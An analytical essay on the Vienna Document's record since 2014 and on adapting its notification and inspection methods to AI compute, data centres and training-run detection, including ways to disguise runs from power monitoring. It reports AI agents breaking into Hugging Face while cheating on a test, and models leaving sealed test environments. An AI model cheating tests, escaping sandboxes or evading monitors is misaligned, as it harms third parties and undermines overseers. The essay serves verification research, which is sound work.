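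The calm years were useful because they made a break in compliance easy to notice, which it would not have been in 1986. Every government expected a full set of figures each December, so it would know within days if a state had stopped sending them. After two decades of routine visits, a refused inspection would also stand out.

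## Compliance from 2014 to 2026

The break came over Ukraine in early 2014. On 26 February, four days after the Ukrainian parliament removed President Viktor Yanukovych, Russia ordered a surprise readiness check of about 150,000 troops in its western and central military districts. The next morning armed men without insignia, whom Russia later acknowledged as its soldiers, seized the regional parliament in Crimea. Over the next eight years Russian officials usually claimed to be complying with the Vienna Document, and until 2021 its wording often supported that claim.

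### The visit to Ukraine

Ukraine's new government was the first to use the provision for voluntary visits. It asked every participating State to send military observers from 5 to 12 March 2014, starting in Odessa. The states discussed the request in Vienna on 4 March, and on 5 March 18 of them were sending a total of 35 unarmed people, according to the OSCE (2014). By the evening of 9 March the group had 56 people from 30 states.

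The visit could start so quickly because it needed only Ukraine's consent. According to TASS's *OSCE military observers to wait in Kherson for permission to visit Crimea* (2014), the group did not need a mandate from the Permanent Council, the OSCE's standing decision-making body, where Russia could have blocked it. A larger civilian monitoring mission did need a consensus decision, which the states reached on 21 March, three days after Russia annexed Crimea. An OSCE update (2014) records that the first monitors deployed within 24 hours of the decision, but their ten teams worked on the Ukrainian mainland.

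The military visitors never entered Crimea. On 6 March, guards near Armyansk, on the land bridge to the peninsula, told them that they needed permission from the Crimean authorities, according to Interfax's *OSCE observers barred from entering Crimea once again* (2014). Guards stopped them again on 7 March. The Moscow Times' *Shots Fired as OSCE Mission Refused Entry to Crimea* (2014) reports that on 8 March they heard warning shots as they neared the checkpoint and went back to Kherson. Another group later tried to enter to watch Ukrainian units leave the peninsula. The men who turned it back at the Turetsky Val checkpoint introduced themselves as Russian officials and Crimean riot police, according to the Kyiv Post's *International military observers denied entry to Crimea*.

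No state had formally refused the visit. Ukraine, the host, wanted the visitors to come, but the men at the checkpoints did not answer to Ukraine, and Moscow was still denying that its troops controlled Crimea. The attempt let officers from 30 countries see that Ukraine had lost control of the road into the peninsula, though by then the takeover was a week old.

Canada, Estonia, Ukraine and the United States also demanded explanations from Russia under Chapter III. Their requests led to three joint meetings of the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation, on 7, 17 and 30 April. By 30 April, Russia had held Crimea for two months and separatists were seizing towns in eastern Ukraine.

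Ukraine extended the voluntary visit to its south and east until 20 March, and smaller teams of foreign officers then continued to work there under the Vienna Document. Russian-backed separatists took one German-led team of eight hostage, and the OSCE had to negotiate (Glod 2025, *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox*). The inspectors' immunities gave them little protection because the separatists had never accepted the document.

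### The last inspection of 2014

On 19 March 2014, the day after the annexation, Sergei Ryzhkov, head of Russia's National Nuclear Threat Reduction Center, said that an upcoming Ukrainian inspection would be the last on Russian territory that year because other states had used up the quota (Interfax, *Defense Ministry*, 2014). Russia was preparing to receive Ukrainian inspectors while it was taking Ukrainian territory, and neither broke the inspection rules.

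For the remaining nine months no state had a right to inspect any area in Russia. During that time, in August, Russian regular units crossed into eastern Ukraine, according to Kyiv and Western governments. Moscow denied it. Russia did not have to do anything dishonest for the quota to run out, because the inspecting states had chosen to use their visits early, and in March they had good reason to. But Glod writes that Russia and Belarus have often used up their quotas early in the year and invited each other for visits. If such visits counted against the quota, the two allies were doing what the chairman's statement in Annex IV of the Stockholm Document had tried to prevent.

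### Large exercises in small pieces

To hold large exercises without observers, Russia relied on the exception in the notification rules for exercises that surprise the troops involved, and on the rule that counts only troops under a single operational command. *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023) describes the pattern NATO members complained of. Russia frequently divided a large exercise into parts, classed some as regular and others as surprise ("snap") exercises, and kept each below the observer threshold of 13,000 troops.

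The totals in circulation for the best-known cases differ widely:

| Exercise | Figure for Vienna Document purposes | Larger figure |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness check, February–March 2014 | None in advance, as a surprise exercise | About 150,000, from the Russian defence minister |
| Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus | 12,700 | About 40,000 to more than 100,000, from Western officials and analysts |
| Zapad-2021, Russia and Belarus | 12,800 in Belarus | 200,000 at all sites, from the Russian defence ministry |
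| Allied Resolve, Belarus, February 2022 | Below the thresholds, according to Moscow | Up to 30,000 Russian troops, expected by NATO |

Western estimates for Zapad-2017 vary widely because analysts disagreed about which simultaneous exercises belonged to it. The Zapad-2021 figures are better evidence because both came from the organisers. Russia publicly advertised a total of 200,000 troops, while the declared part in Belarus was 200 troops below the observer threshold.

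A general staff can split its training into smaller exercises, each under its own command, to stay below the thresholds. It can train 100,000 troops in eight exercises of 12,500 without inviting observers, or 102,000 in twelve exercises of 8,500 without giving notice.

Russia defended the surprise exercises by arguing that notice would defeat their purpose, as the West had argued when it asked for the exception in Stockholm. NATO had also counted simultaneous exercises separately, in September 1988. But Russia used the exception differently. Its check of February 2014 lasted until 3 March, well beyond the 72 hours allowed without observers, and involved nearly four times the 40,000 troops allowed without a forecast, though that limit may not have applied to surprise exercises. The check also drew attention towards Ukraine's northern and eastern borders during the takeover in the south.

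The United States also complained that Russia did not report its forces in Crimea, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Crimea presented the same obstacle to inspection as the Georgian regions, and a Western government that asked Moscow rather than Kyiv for access would have implied that Crimea was Russian.

### Spring 2021

In the spring of 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine, and Ukraine again asked for an explanation under Chapter III. Russia refused, insisting that it had no obligation to respond, according to Rosa Hernández's *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment* (2023).

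Russia's failure to reply was a clearer breach than anything in the dispute over exercises, since even a bland answer within 48 hours would have met the requirement. Moscow may have stayed silent because answering in writing would have meant accepting that Ukraine was entitled to ask.

Russia nevertheless admitted inspectors. A Swiss team visited the Voronezh and Belgorod regions near the Ukrainian border. Sweden and Estonia, which doubted that Russia was reducing its forces near Voronezh as expected, also sent personnel in April. Glod reports that they found no evidence of a supply of stores, equipment or vehicles. Such logistics help distinguish an army about to attack from one on exercise. Russia did not attack that spring.

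If all three visits counted as inspections, they used up Russia's quota for 2021. When the build-up resumed that autumn, no state could have demanded another inspection until 1 January 2022.

Russia was still using its own verification rights in 2021. It made its last verification visit to Romania that year, according to the Romanian defence ministry, which was refuting an online rumour that Russian inspectors had toured Romanian bases in 2023 (Ion, 2026, *MApN clarifică situația inspecțiilor militare rusești*).

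### The refusal before the invasion

In January 2022 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise, Allied Resolve, which gave Russia a reason to move large forces into Belarus, north of Kyiv. Latvia requested an inspection to find out the size of the Russian activity and whether Russia should have given notice of it. Russia rejected the request, citing Covid-19. The Latvian defence ministry replied that the pandemic had not prevented Russia from holding a massive military manoeuvre at the same time. Russia then announced that it would host no more inspections or evaluation visits, again citing the pandemic.

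Nobody had the authority to rule on whether the pandemic counted as force majeure under the document. Covid seriously obstructed international visits in those years, which gave Russia's excuse some basis, but the excuse was weak because Russia had admitted inspectors in the spring of 2021, during the same pandemic. The timing was also convenient for Russia, which had owed a new set of three inspections since 1 January.

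Ukraine invoked Chapter III again in February 2022, asking Russia for details of the build-up. By the document's deadlines, the request would have gone out around 11 February. When Russia did not answer, Ukraine called an emergency meeting of the participating States for 15 February. According to the Wikipedia article *Vienna Document*, fewer than 11 such meetings had been held in the previous thirty-plus years. Russia invaded on 24 February, nine days after the meeting.

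As in 1991, the consultation procedure ran on time but could not force anyone to withdraw. Rosa-Hernández credits it, however, with making it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to call out the build-up publicly. Ukraine could point to a specific question, a deadline and Russia's failure to answer, instead of relying on accusations based on secret intelligence.

### The data exchange after the invasion

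According to the German Federal Foreign Office, Russia made its temporary suspension permanent from March 2022. Russia never called it permanent. In August 2022 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that the Vienna Document "remains formally in force" but had no prospect of practical implementation. He argued that without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence, much the same objection that Marshal Akhromeyev had made in 1986. In March 2023 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia did not renounce its obligations, but that its actions would depend on how other countries fulfilled theirs.

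By then Russia had also stopped sending data. Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of its arms control delegation in Vienna, wrote in a letter that Russia would not supply figures on its armed forces for 2023. The letter is much more likely to date from January 2023 than January 2022, because it cited Ukraine's refusal to take part in the 2023 exchange. Rosa Hernández dates it to 16 January 2022, and Glod also places the suspension a few weeks before the invasion. A halt that early would have been another warning of the invasion.

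Gavrilov also blamed the Czech Republic, which had suspended its commitments towards Russia. He reasoned that any data Russia sent to the other states would also reach the Czechs and Ukrainians. Western governments had a similar problem, because even if they stopped sending their figures to Moscow, Belarus could pass them on, as Rosa-Hernández points out. Belarus had announced in mid-2022 that it would resume verification.

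Nearly all the other states kept supplying data. By February 2023, 50 states had supplied their data for the year, an official from one of them told Rosa Hernández. Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine sent theirs late, and Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years. With Russia, that makes all 57 states. Glod writes that 52 states reported on time in 2023, which does not match the official's list unless she counted some of the late ones or meant a different exchange.

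### Russia's complaints

In his letter, Gavrilov accused 29 states, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, of failing to send certain notifications on time. He also complained that the Netherlands had removed Russia from its list of recipients, and that Bulgaria, France and Poland had not invited Russian representatives to their military bases. In March 2023 he added that Russia had learned from the press about the start of Orion-23, a multinational exercise in France, on 16 February. He said the Western states had not even agreed on dates for the annual meeting on compliance.

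Some of this was true. Douglas (2025) confirms in *Die OSZE als Gradmesser multilateraler Sicherheit* that several governments stopped sending information to Russia after the invasion. The American government denied being one of them and said it still sent its notifications to every participating State, including Russia. The complaint about Orion-23 is valid only if the exercise had enough troops in the field under one command to require notification, and Gavrilov did not say how many troops took part.

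The timing suggests that the breaches listed in Russia's letter were not why it stopped complying. Russia had refused to answer Ukraine in 2021 and to admit Latvian inspectors in January 2022, before any of those breaches occurred. The breaches may explain why Russia has not resumed compliance. By 2023 it could receive little information from some of its neighbours even if it complied, so the exchange had lost most of the reciprocity that made it worthwhile for Moscow in 2009 and 2010.

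### What still operates

Douglas reported in December 2025, after interviewing military advisers and OSCE staff, that inspections, evaluation visits and joint inspection exercises still take place every week. From 1992 to 2012 there were, on average, between two and three visits a week. Douglas gives no number, so activity could have halved since then and still match her description.

She divides the states into three groups. The large majority follows the rules reliably. Others, mainly NATO members near the Russian border, still comply formally but withhold sensitive information from certain states. A third group is passive and sends incomplete data, selective answers or nothing. The German Federal Foreign Office says that Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the document only to a limited extent because of their recent wars.

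Much of the surviving activity is therefore between states that have little to fear from one another. It still has some value as practice. Military advisers told Douglas that the exchanges would be a fallback if the political bodies remained deadlocked. Any ceasefire in Ukraine would also need people who know how to verify one. But several states have cut their verification units to save money or because they could no longer justify them politically. Experienced inspectors are leaving, and their successors have known the OSCE only in its present crisis.

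A new database, in use since 2024, has somewhat improved the data exchange. The OSCE secretariat told Douglas that false entries now show up much faster and that states have become more careful about what they report.

Political cooperation recovered a little in 2026. In March the states agreed on a budget for the first time in five years, about ten per cent smaller than the 2021 budget and with more than a hundred fewer posts. At the end of November they agreed on a budget of 123 million euros for 2027, according to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026). Russia and the United States joined the consensus.

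In June the OSCE's Secretary General, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed five ways to modernise instruments such as the Vienna Document. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026) lists them:

- judging forces by whether they are sufficient for defence, instead of aiming for equal numbers;
- curbing military coercion and deliberate ambiguity;
- building a shared, current picture of military activity in place of exchanges of historical data;
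- updating the reporting procedures for unforeseen troop movements;
- adapting inspections to more mobile and technically advanced armies.

The proposals address real weaknesses. A government learns little about a drone war from a yearly table of tanks, and Russia for years exploited the rules on unforeseen movements. But Sinirlioğlu could only propose changes, which still needed consensus. Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister and that year's OSCE chairman, spoke of preparing for an opportunity that the speakers expected only after the war.

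According to the Bundestag's *Experten befürworten eine Stärkung der OSZE als Dialogforum* (2026), Wolfgang Zellner, a researcher in Hamburg, told a German parliamentary hearing in September that states should begin planning at once and without consensus. At the same hearing, Alexander Graef of the European Leadership Network called for limited military contacts with Moscow before any political normalisation.

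The foreign ministers' meeting in Lugano on 3 and 4 December 2026 did not change the Vienna Document. Russia and Belarus declared that conditions were not right even for discussing an update of conventional arms control, and asked NATO and EU members to show restraint in their exercises, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026). The Swiss chair initiated three joint statements, one of them on managing risk during conflicts, according to UA.News' *W Lugano zakończyło się spotkanie Rady Ministerialnej OBWE* (2026), but such statements do not amend the document.

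The meeting also ended without a chair for 2027. Infobae's *El consejo ministerial de la OSCE se cierra sin acuerdo* (2026) lists six candidates and the vetoes against them: Russia routinely blocks NATO members, Turkey objects to Cyprus, and the European Union objects to Georgia. Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss state secretary, warned that without a chair the Permanent Council could not meet. States could presumably still send each other data and inspectors, since they do so directly. A Chapter III meeting of all the states would be harder to hold, because in 2014 such a meeting was held as a joint session of the Permanent Council and the Forum.

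### Whether a treaty would have held

Glod lists the lack of enforcement among the main weaknesses of the OSCE's instruments, and says that without binding mechanisms states can disregard agreements with few consequences. Legally binding agreements on European and nuclear arms provide a test of this claim, and four of them failed or lapsed in the same years.

| Agreement | Form | How it ended or stopped working |
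|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Legal | The United States left in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
| Open Skies Treaty | Legal | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; a few flights continue among the remaining members |
| CFE Treaty | Legal | Russia stopped complying in December 2007 and left in November 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
| New START | Legal | Russia suspended it in February 2023; it expired in early 2026 |
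| Vienna Document | Political | Russia refused inspections from January 2022 and data for 2023; the other states continue |

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is the closest comparison in time. According to ICAN (2026), a campaign against nuclear weapons, Russia stopped sharing information and admitting inspectors, and from June 2023 the United States withheld its own data and refused inspections as a countermeasure. The legally binding data exchange thus ended within about two months of the politically binding one. ICAN thinks Russia almost certainly meant to use arms control as leverage over Ukraine, which would explain why it made so little difference whether an agreement was legally binding.

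Western governments had a clear legal case under the CFE Treaty, but Russia still refused the treaty's inspections for nearly 16 years. It admitted inspectors under the Vienna Document for 14 of those years. Russia notified the Netherlands, the CFE Treaty's depositary, of its withdrawal on 9 June 2023 and left on 7 November, after the required notice period. This procedure gave other governments an exact date for the end of Russia's membership, which they do not have for the Vienna Document, but no information about Russian tanks.

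The INF Treaty shows that legal force cannot replace inspection. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001, long before the dispute over the Russian missile, so when Russia denied the violation, neither government had a right under the treaty to inspect. The Vienna Document was better in this respect because its inspection quota renewed each January.

Legal force also did not prevent the United States from withdrawing from two of the four treaties. It did so lawfully, after complaining about Russian conduct, and Russia then left one of them, Open Skies, as well. Open Skies was also losing some of its purpose, since many governments can now buy satellite images of what they once needed an aircraft to see.

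There is still a case for a treaty. Neither side established that the other had exceeded New START's numerical limits, although this was harder to check after February 2023. Russia may therefore have respected the limits for longer than it allowed inspections, perhaps because it took the legal obligation more seriously, or because it had no use for more warheads. The comparison does not show which. A legally binding Vienna Document might also have made Russia's refusal of January 2022 more embarrassing. But Russia was about to break the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force, which it had accepted as law for more than 75 years, and another treaty on inspections would hardly have stopped it.

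### Restraint

In 1986 Barry hoped only for an effect on Soviet decisions "at the margin". No such effect was visible in Russia's decisions to invade Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. Glod writes that the Vienna Document "cannot prevent a determined state from invading", and Douglas writes that it was not designed to prevent wars of aggression.

Russia's behaviour before 2022 suggests that it preferred to avoid an open breach, since a government that did not care about the thresholds would not have declared 12,700 troops. But this preference constrained Russia little, because it could hold a large exercise and still declare a small one. If the rules had counted troops by region instead of by command, it would have had to choose between the two.

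The spring of 2021 is the best candidate for a case in which inspections restrained Russia, but nobody has shown that they did. Russia admitted inspectors and announced in late April that its troops would return to base, though much of the equipment stayed near the border. In mid-April, President Biden had offered Putin a summit, which explains the announcement at least as well as the inspections do.

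### Refusal as a warning

Even a regime that cannot restrain a state may help others to see what it is about to do. Negotiators had hoped for this since Helsinki, and three episodes show how well it worked:

| Episode | Russia's answer under Chapter III | Inspections in Russia | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2014 | Discussed at three joint meetings | Accepted until the quota ran out | Annexation of Crimea, then war in eastern Ukraine |
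| Spring 2021 | Refused | Accepted | No invasion |
| January–February 2022 | None | Refused | Invasion on 24 February |

Refusing to answer a question did not reliably predict an invasion, since Russia refused in 2021 and did not invade. Accepting inspectors was not reassuring either, because Russia agreed to receive a Ukrainian team in the month it annexed Crimea. Refusing inspectors is the only response that appears just once in the table, immediately before the full-scale invasion. One case cannot establish a rule, but governments had reason to take that refusal seriously at the time.

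How strongly a refused inspection suggests a coming invasion depends on how often a government that was not planning to invade would also refuse. Suppose that in early January another government thought Russia was equally likely to be planning an invasion or bluffing, and 90 per cent likely to refuse inspectors if it meant to invade. If a bluffing Russia would refuse only 10 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the probability of invasion from 50 to 90 per cent. If it would refuse half the time, because uncertainty makes a bluff more effective, the probability rises only to 64 per cent. The pandemic made an innocent refusal more plausible, so the refusal was weaker evidence of an invasion, which may be partly why Russia cited the pandemic.

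The refusal also came late for governments with good intelligence. The United States had been warning of an invasion since the autumn, based on satellite images and other intelligence that four inspectors could not have matched. But the rejected request gave a state like Latvia its own evidence to show others, about five weeks before the attack.

It did not settle their argument. President Zelensky publicly played down the danger at the end of January. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv for talks on the morning of the invasion, and German officials had to get him out by road.

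## What an AI version would notify and inspect

Every duty in the Vienna Document is based on something governments can count, such as troops, tanks or declared units. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. Developers train a large model by running a huge number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips for weeks or months. These operations adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The total number of operations, or training compute, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses training compute as a proxy for danger because it is unclear how else to tell dangerous development from safe development.

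### Training runs and data centres

Governments already use computing thresholds to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. An AI document could require notice of any training run above 10^26 operations, much as the Stockholm Document did for exercises of at least 13,000 troops.

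A company could avoid notification by training one model in stages, each below the threshold, much as Russia divided one exercise among several commands. The threshold would therefore have to apply to the total training that goes into a model, including later rounds that refine it.

States could also make large data centres notifiable, since buildings are easier to find than computations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart. It measures a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

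The exact threshold would matter a good deal. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), which cites Epoch. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that, or about 78,000. Horinger would be covered by a threshold of 75,000 but not by one of 100,000. Negotiators would probably argue over the threshold for as long as they did over the 13,000-troop one.

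### One run against the Stockholm deadlines

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second, about a third of an H100's peak. Together the chips perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days.

The 42-day notice period is longer than the training run. A company could still give that much notice, but it would have to fix its plans at least 42 days before starting. If it gave none, it could finish training the model in less than the 42 days other governments should have had to study the announcement.

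The inspection deadline suits this run better. If another government sent its request as the run began and inspectors entered 36 hours later, 4.5 per cent of the work would be done. Adding four hours for the decision and six for the journey, as in the earlier example of a 14-day exercise, raises the share to about 6 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of the exercise.

A different cluster or run size changes the result completely. The last column of the table repeats the earlier model of uninformed inspections, with three two-day visits on random dates, but assumes that the inspectors already know the site.

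| Operations | Chips | Length of run | Share done after 36 hours | Chance that a visit coincides with the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10,000 | 331 days | 0.5% | Over 99% |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 33 days | 4.5% | 26% |
| 10^26 | 300,000 | 11 days | 14% | 10% |
| 10^26 | 1.11 million | 3 days | 50% | 4% |
| 10^26 | 2.5 million | 32 hours | Finished | 3% |
| 10^25 | 100,000 | 3.3 days | 45% | 4% |
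| 10^27 | 1.11 million | 30 days | 5% | 24% |

These cluster sizes are realistic. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months. The largest site could therefore have completed the same run in 33 days in 2024 and in three days by November 2026. When Epoch AI launched its database of data centres, it projected that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At that size, a run of 10^26 operations would end four hours before inspectors had to be let in.

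The table overstates the difficulty in one respect. Companies with a million chips also use them to serve customers and can train models far larger than 10^26. A run of 10^27 on Colossus 2 would still last a month. Inspectors would mostly miss runs just above the threshold on very large sites. These runs matter less if the threshold is well chosen.

### A calendar and a data exchange

An annual calendar of training runs would be harder for companies than the calendar of exercises was for defence ministries. Developers often change their plans after seeing the results of smaller experiments, and a competitor who read the calendar would learn when to expect the next model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot publish. A notice sent to every participating state would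 probably reach competitors soon.

A calendar of new data centres would be easier to keep than one of training runs, because data centres take longer to build than models take to train, and Epoch already tracks their construction through building permits and satellite images. The calendar would show when a country could start a larger training run, but not when a company planned to start one.

A yearly data exchange would quickly go out of date. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a table complete on 1 January would cover less than a third of the capacity in use by the end of the year. Single sites can change even faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the estimate for OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, rising from 509,000 to 764,000 H100-equivalents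 on 28 October 2026. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* gives Abilene and Colossus 2 a combined 2.12 million in November, which leaves about a million for Abilene. The CFE Treaty required a report whenever a unit's equipment changed by 10 per cent, and a similar rule would suit data centres better than the Vienna Document's yearly December deadline.

Outside estimates are a useful but rough check on such declarations. Epoch AI lists the power of Colossus 2 as 1,246 megawatts in its main table but as 946 in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The lower figure would make Colossus 2 the second-largest site by power, after Anthropic and Amazon's in New Carlisle.

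Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of chips instead of a list of buildings. Each country would report which data centres hold AI chips, how many they hold and who owns them. Inspectors would then check that a random sample of the chips was there. If 1 per cent of the declared chips at a site are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one gap, whether the site has 50,000 chips or a million. A host could bring in chips from another site before the visit, as a commander might borrow tanks, so the registry would have to identify each chip individually. New chips are easier to track from the start because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

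### Sites that nobody declared

Sampling declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones, and a similar weakness proved serious in nuclear arms control. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the record of three kinds of nuclear agreement. The early inspection system for non-proliferation concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the system considerably. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems, all of which had weaker predecessors. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI whose gaps states can close quickly once they have the political will. European states took a similar course between 1975 and 1990.

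An AI agreement would also fail first at hidden sites, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals to find which policies would still work as the compute needed for a violation falls. Monitoring known sites and tracking new chips held up fairly well, but finding hidden chips did not, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

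Much of the world's AI computing capacity is already hard to locate. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so large sites Epoch tracked in July 2026 accounted for about 27 per cent of deployed AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier Epoch count that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that owned them. Chinese owners held 1.1 million of the rest, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or owners Epoch could not identify. An agreement would therefore begin with a large stock of chips that only their owners could locate.

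### Inside the data centre

The Stockholm Document kept inspectors out of closed installations, which was tolerable when they were looking for tanks in open fields. The same exception would make an AI inspection almost worthless, because from outside the fence a team would see only cooling equipment and power lines, which satellite images already show. The evaluation visit is therefore the better model.

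Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. They would like chips to report their own location securely, but in 2024 they expected this to take at least two years. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras now. Baker, Kulp and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Staff-based methods need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. States could probably evade the technical methods until engineers have developed them much further.

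*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would instead provide for continuous checks at declared sites. It cites as a precedent American meat inspectors, without whom a slaughterhouse may not operate.

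#### Power

Between visits, a power meter could help inspectors distinguish training from inference. When thousands of chips train one model together, they all compute and then all exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power consumption rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, doesn't produce this rhythm.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a method that follows the rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, with two meter readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. They also tested eight ways of disguising a run. Only one defeated the method over five minutes, and over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised that way. In small-scale tests, that disguise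 required 93 to 267 per cent more compute. If that held at full scale, the 33-day run would take 64 to 121 days.

Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar cycle also sets off the alarm. For the day-long test, Kimpson and colleagues assume a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, metering the 96 sites that Epoch tracked in November 2026 would produce about 35 false alarms a year if all of them had declared only inference. Most would be in the United States, which under a Vienna-style quota would have to accept three inspections.

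Measurements closer to the chip are more precise but require more access. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already produce about themselves. Kimpson and colleagues cite 98.2 per cent accuracy for a classifier of this type, falling to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads. The operator also controls the equipment that produces these readings.

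#### Logs

Inspectors could also ask for records of what each chip did. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator shows that its declared work leaves too few chip-hours for a forbidden run, and a verifier repeats part of that work to confirm it.

Inspectors can rule out a hidden run only if the operator's records are nearly complete. In the example, a run of 10^26 operations uses about 79 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so its operator must account for more than 91 per cent of them. On Colossus 2, a hidden run would take up only 0.8 per cent of the year's capacity, so the operator would have to account for more than 99 per cent. Few operators could do that, given repairs, idle time and failed jobs.

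The verifier would also need a computer that both sides trust to repeat the work without leaking it, which Scher and Thiergart think would be difficult to achieve. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from the link between the data centre and the outside world to reduce the trust required. It does not cover undeclared computers.

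### What inspectors could not easily see

Even a thorough inspection of one site would miss a training run spread over many. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places may be able to train a large model together, so states might have to monitor fairly small data centres. If no efficiency were lost to communication, 20 such groups could finish the example run in 33 days, and each would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

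Inference poses a different problem, because inspectors would recognise it and see nothing wrong. An ordinary chatbot service and many AI agents doing dangerous work might look much the same on a power meter. A training threshold would also not have covered the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

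Researchers can carry better training algorithms to another laboratory in their heads. The weights of a finished model are a file that someone could copy out of the building before the inspectors arrive, whereas a state that hides a tank still has to keep it somewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep weights inside a data centre. States could then monitor how the data centre is used.

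Inspectors who obtained a model's weights would still have trouble determining what the model could do. INF Treaty inspectors used physical measurements to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. AI has no comparable test that experts would all accept, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

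### Questions about incidents

The Vienna Document's procedure for questioning unusual activity is the easiest part to apply to AI, because it needs no thresholds or inspectors. If an AI system caused harm abroad, the affected government could ask the developer's government what happened and expect a reply within 48 hours.

The Hugging Face case suggests that 48 hours is too short for a full answer. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If a government had asked on the day of the disclosure, an honest reply by 18 July would have been that nobody knew who was behind it. An army can answer faster because it usually knows where its divisions are. An AI version would need a quick first reply and a later, fuller one.

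Investigators would also need access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research to document the incident. METR was also investigating cases in which Anthropic's models had left sealed test environments and entered other organisations' systems. It proposes to read transcripts, interview staff and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, none of which a foreign ministry could do with only a written answer.

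### What outside evaluators have seen

Outside evaluators obtained much deeper access to AI laboratories in 2026 than before. All of it was voluntary:

| Evaluator and company | Team and time | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | One-month assessment, February–March | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information | Companies could withdraw silently or remove information |
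| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Company hardware, offices and internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, announced in November | Selected models, some unreleased, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Contact with staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must go through the company |
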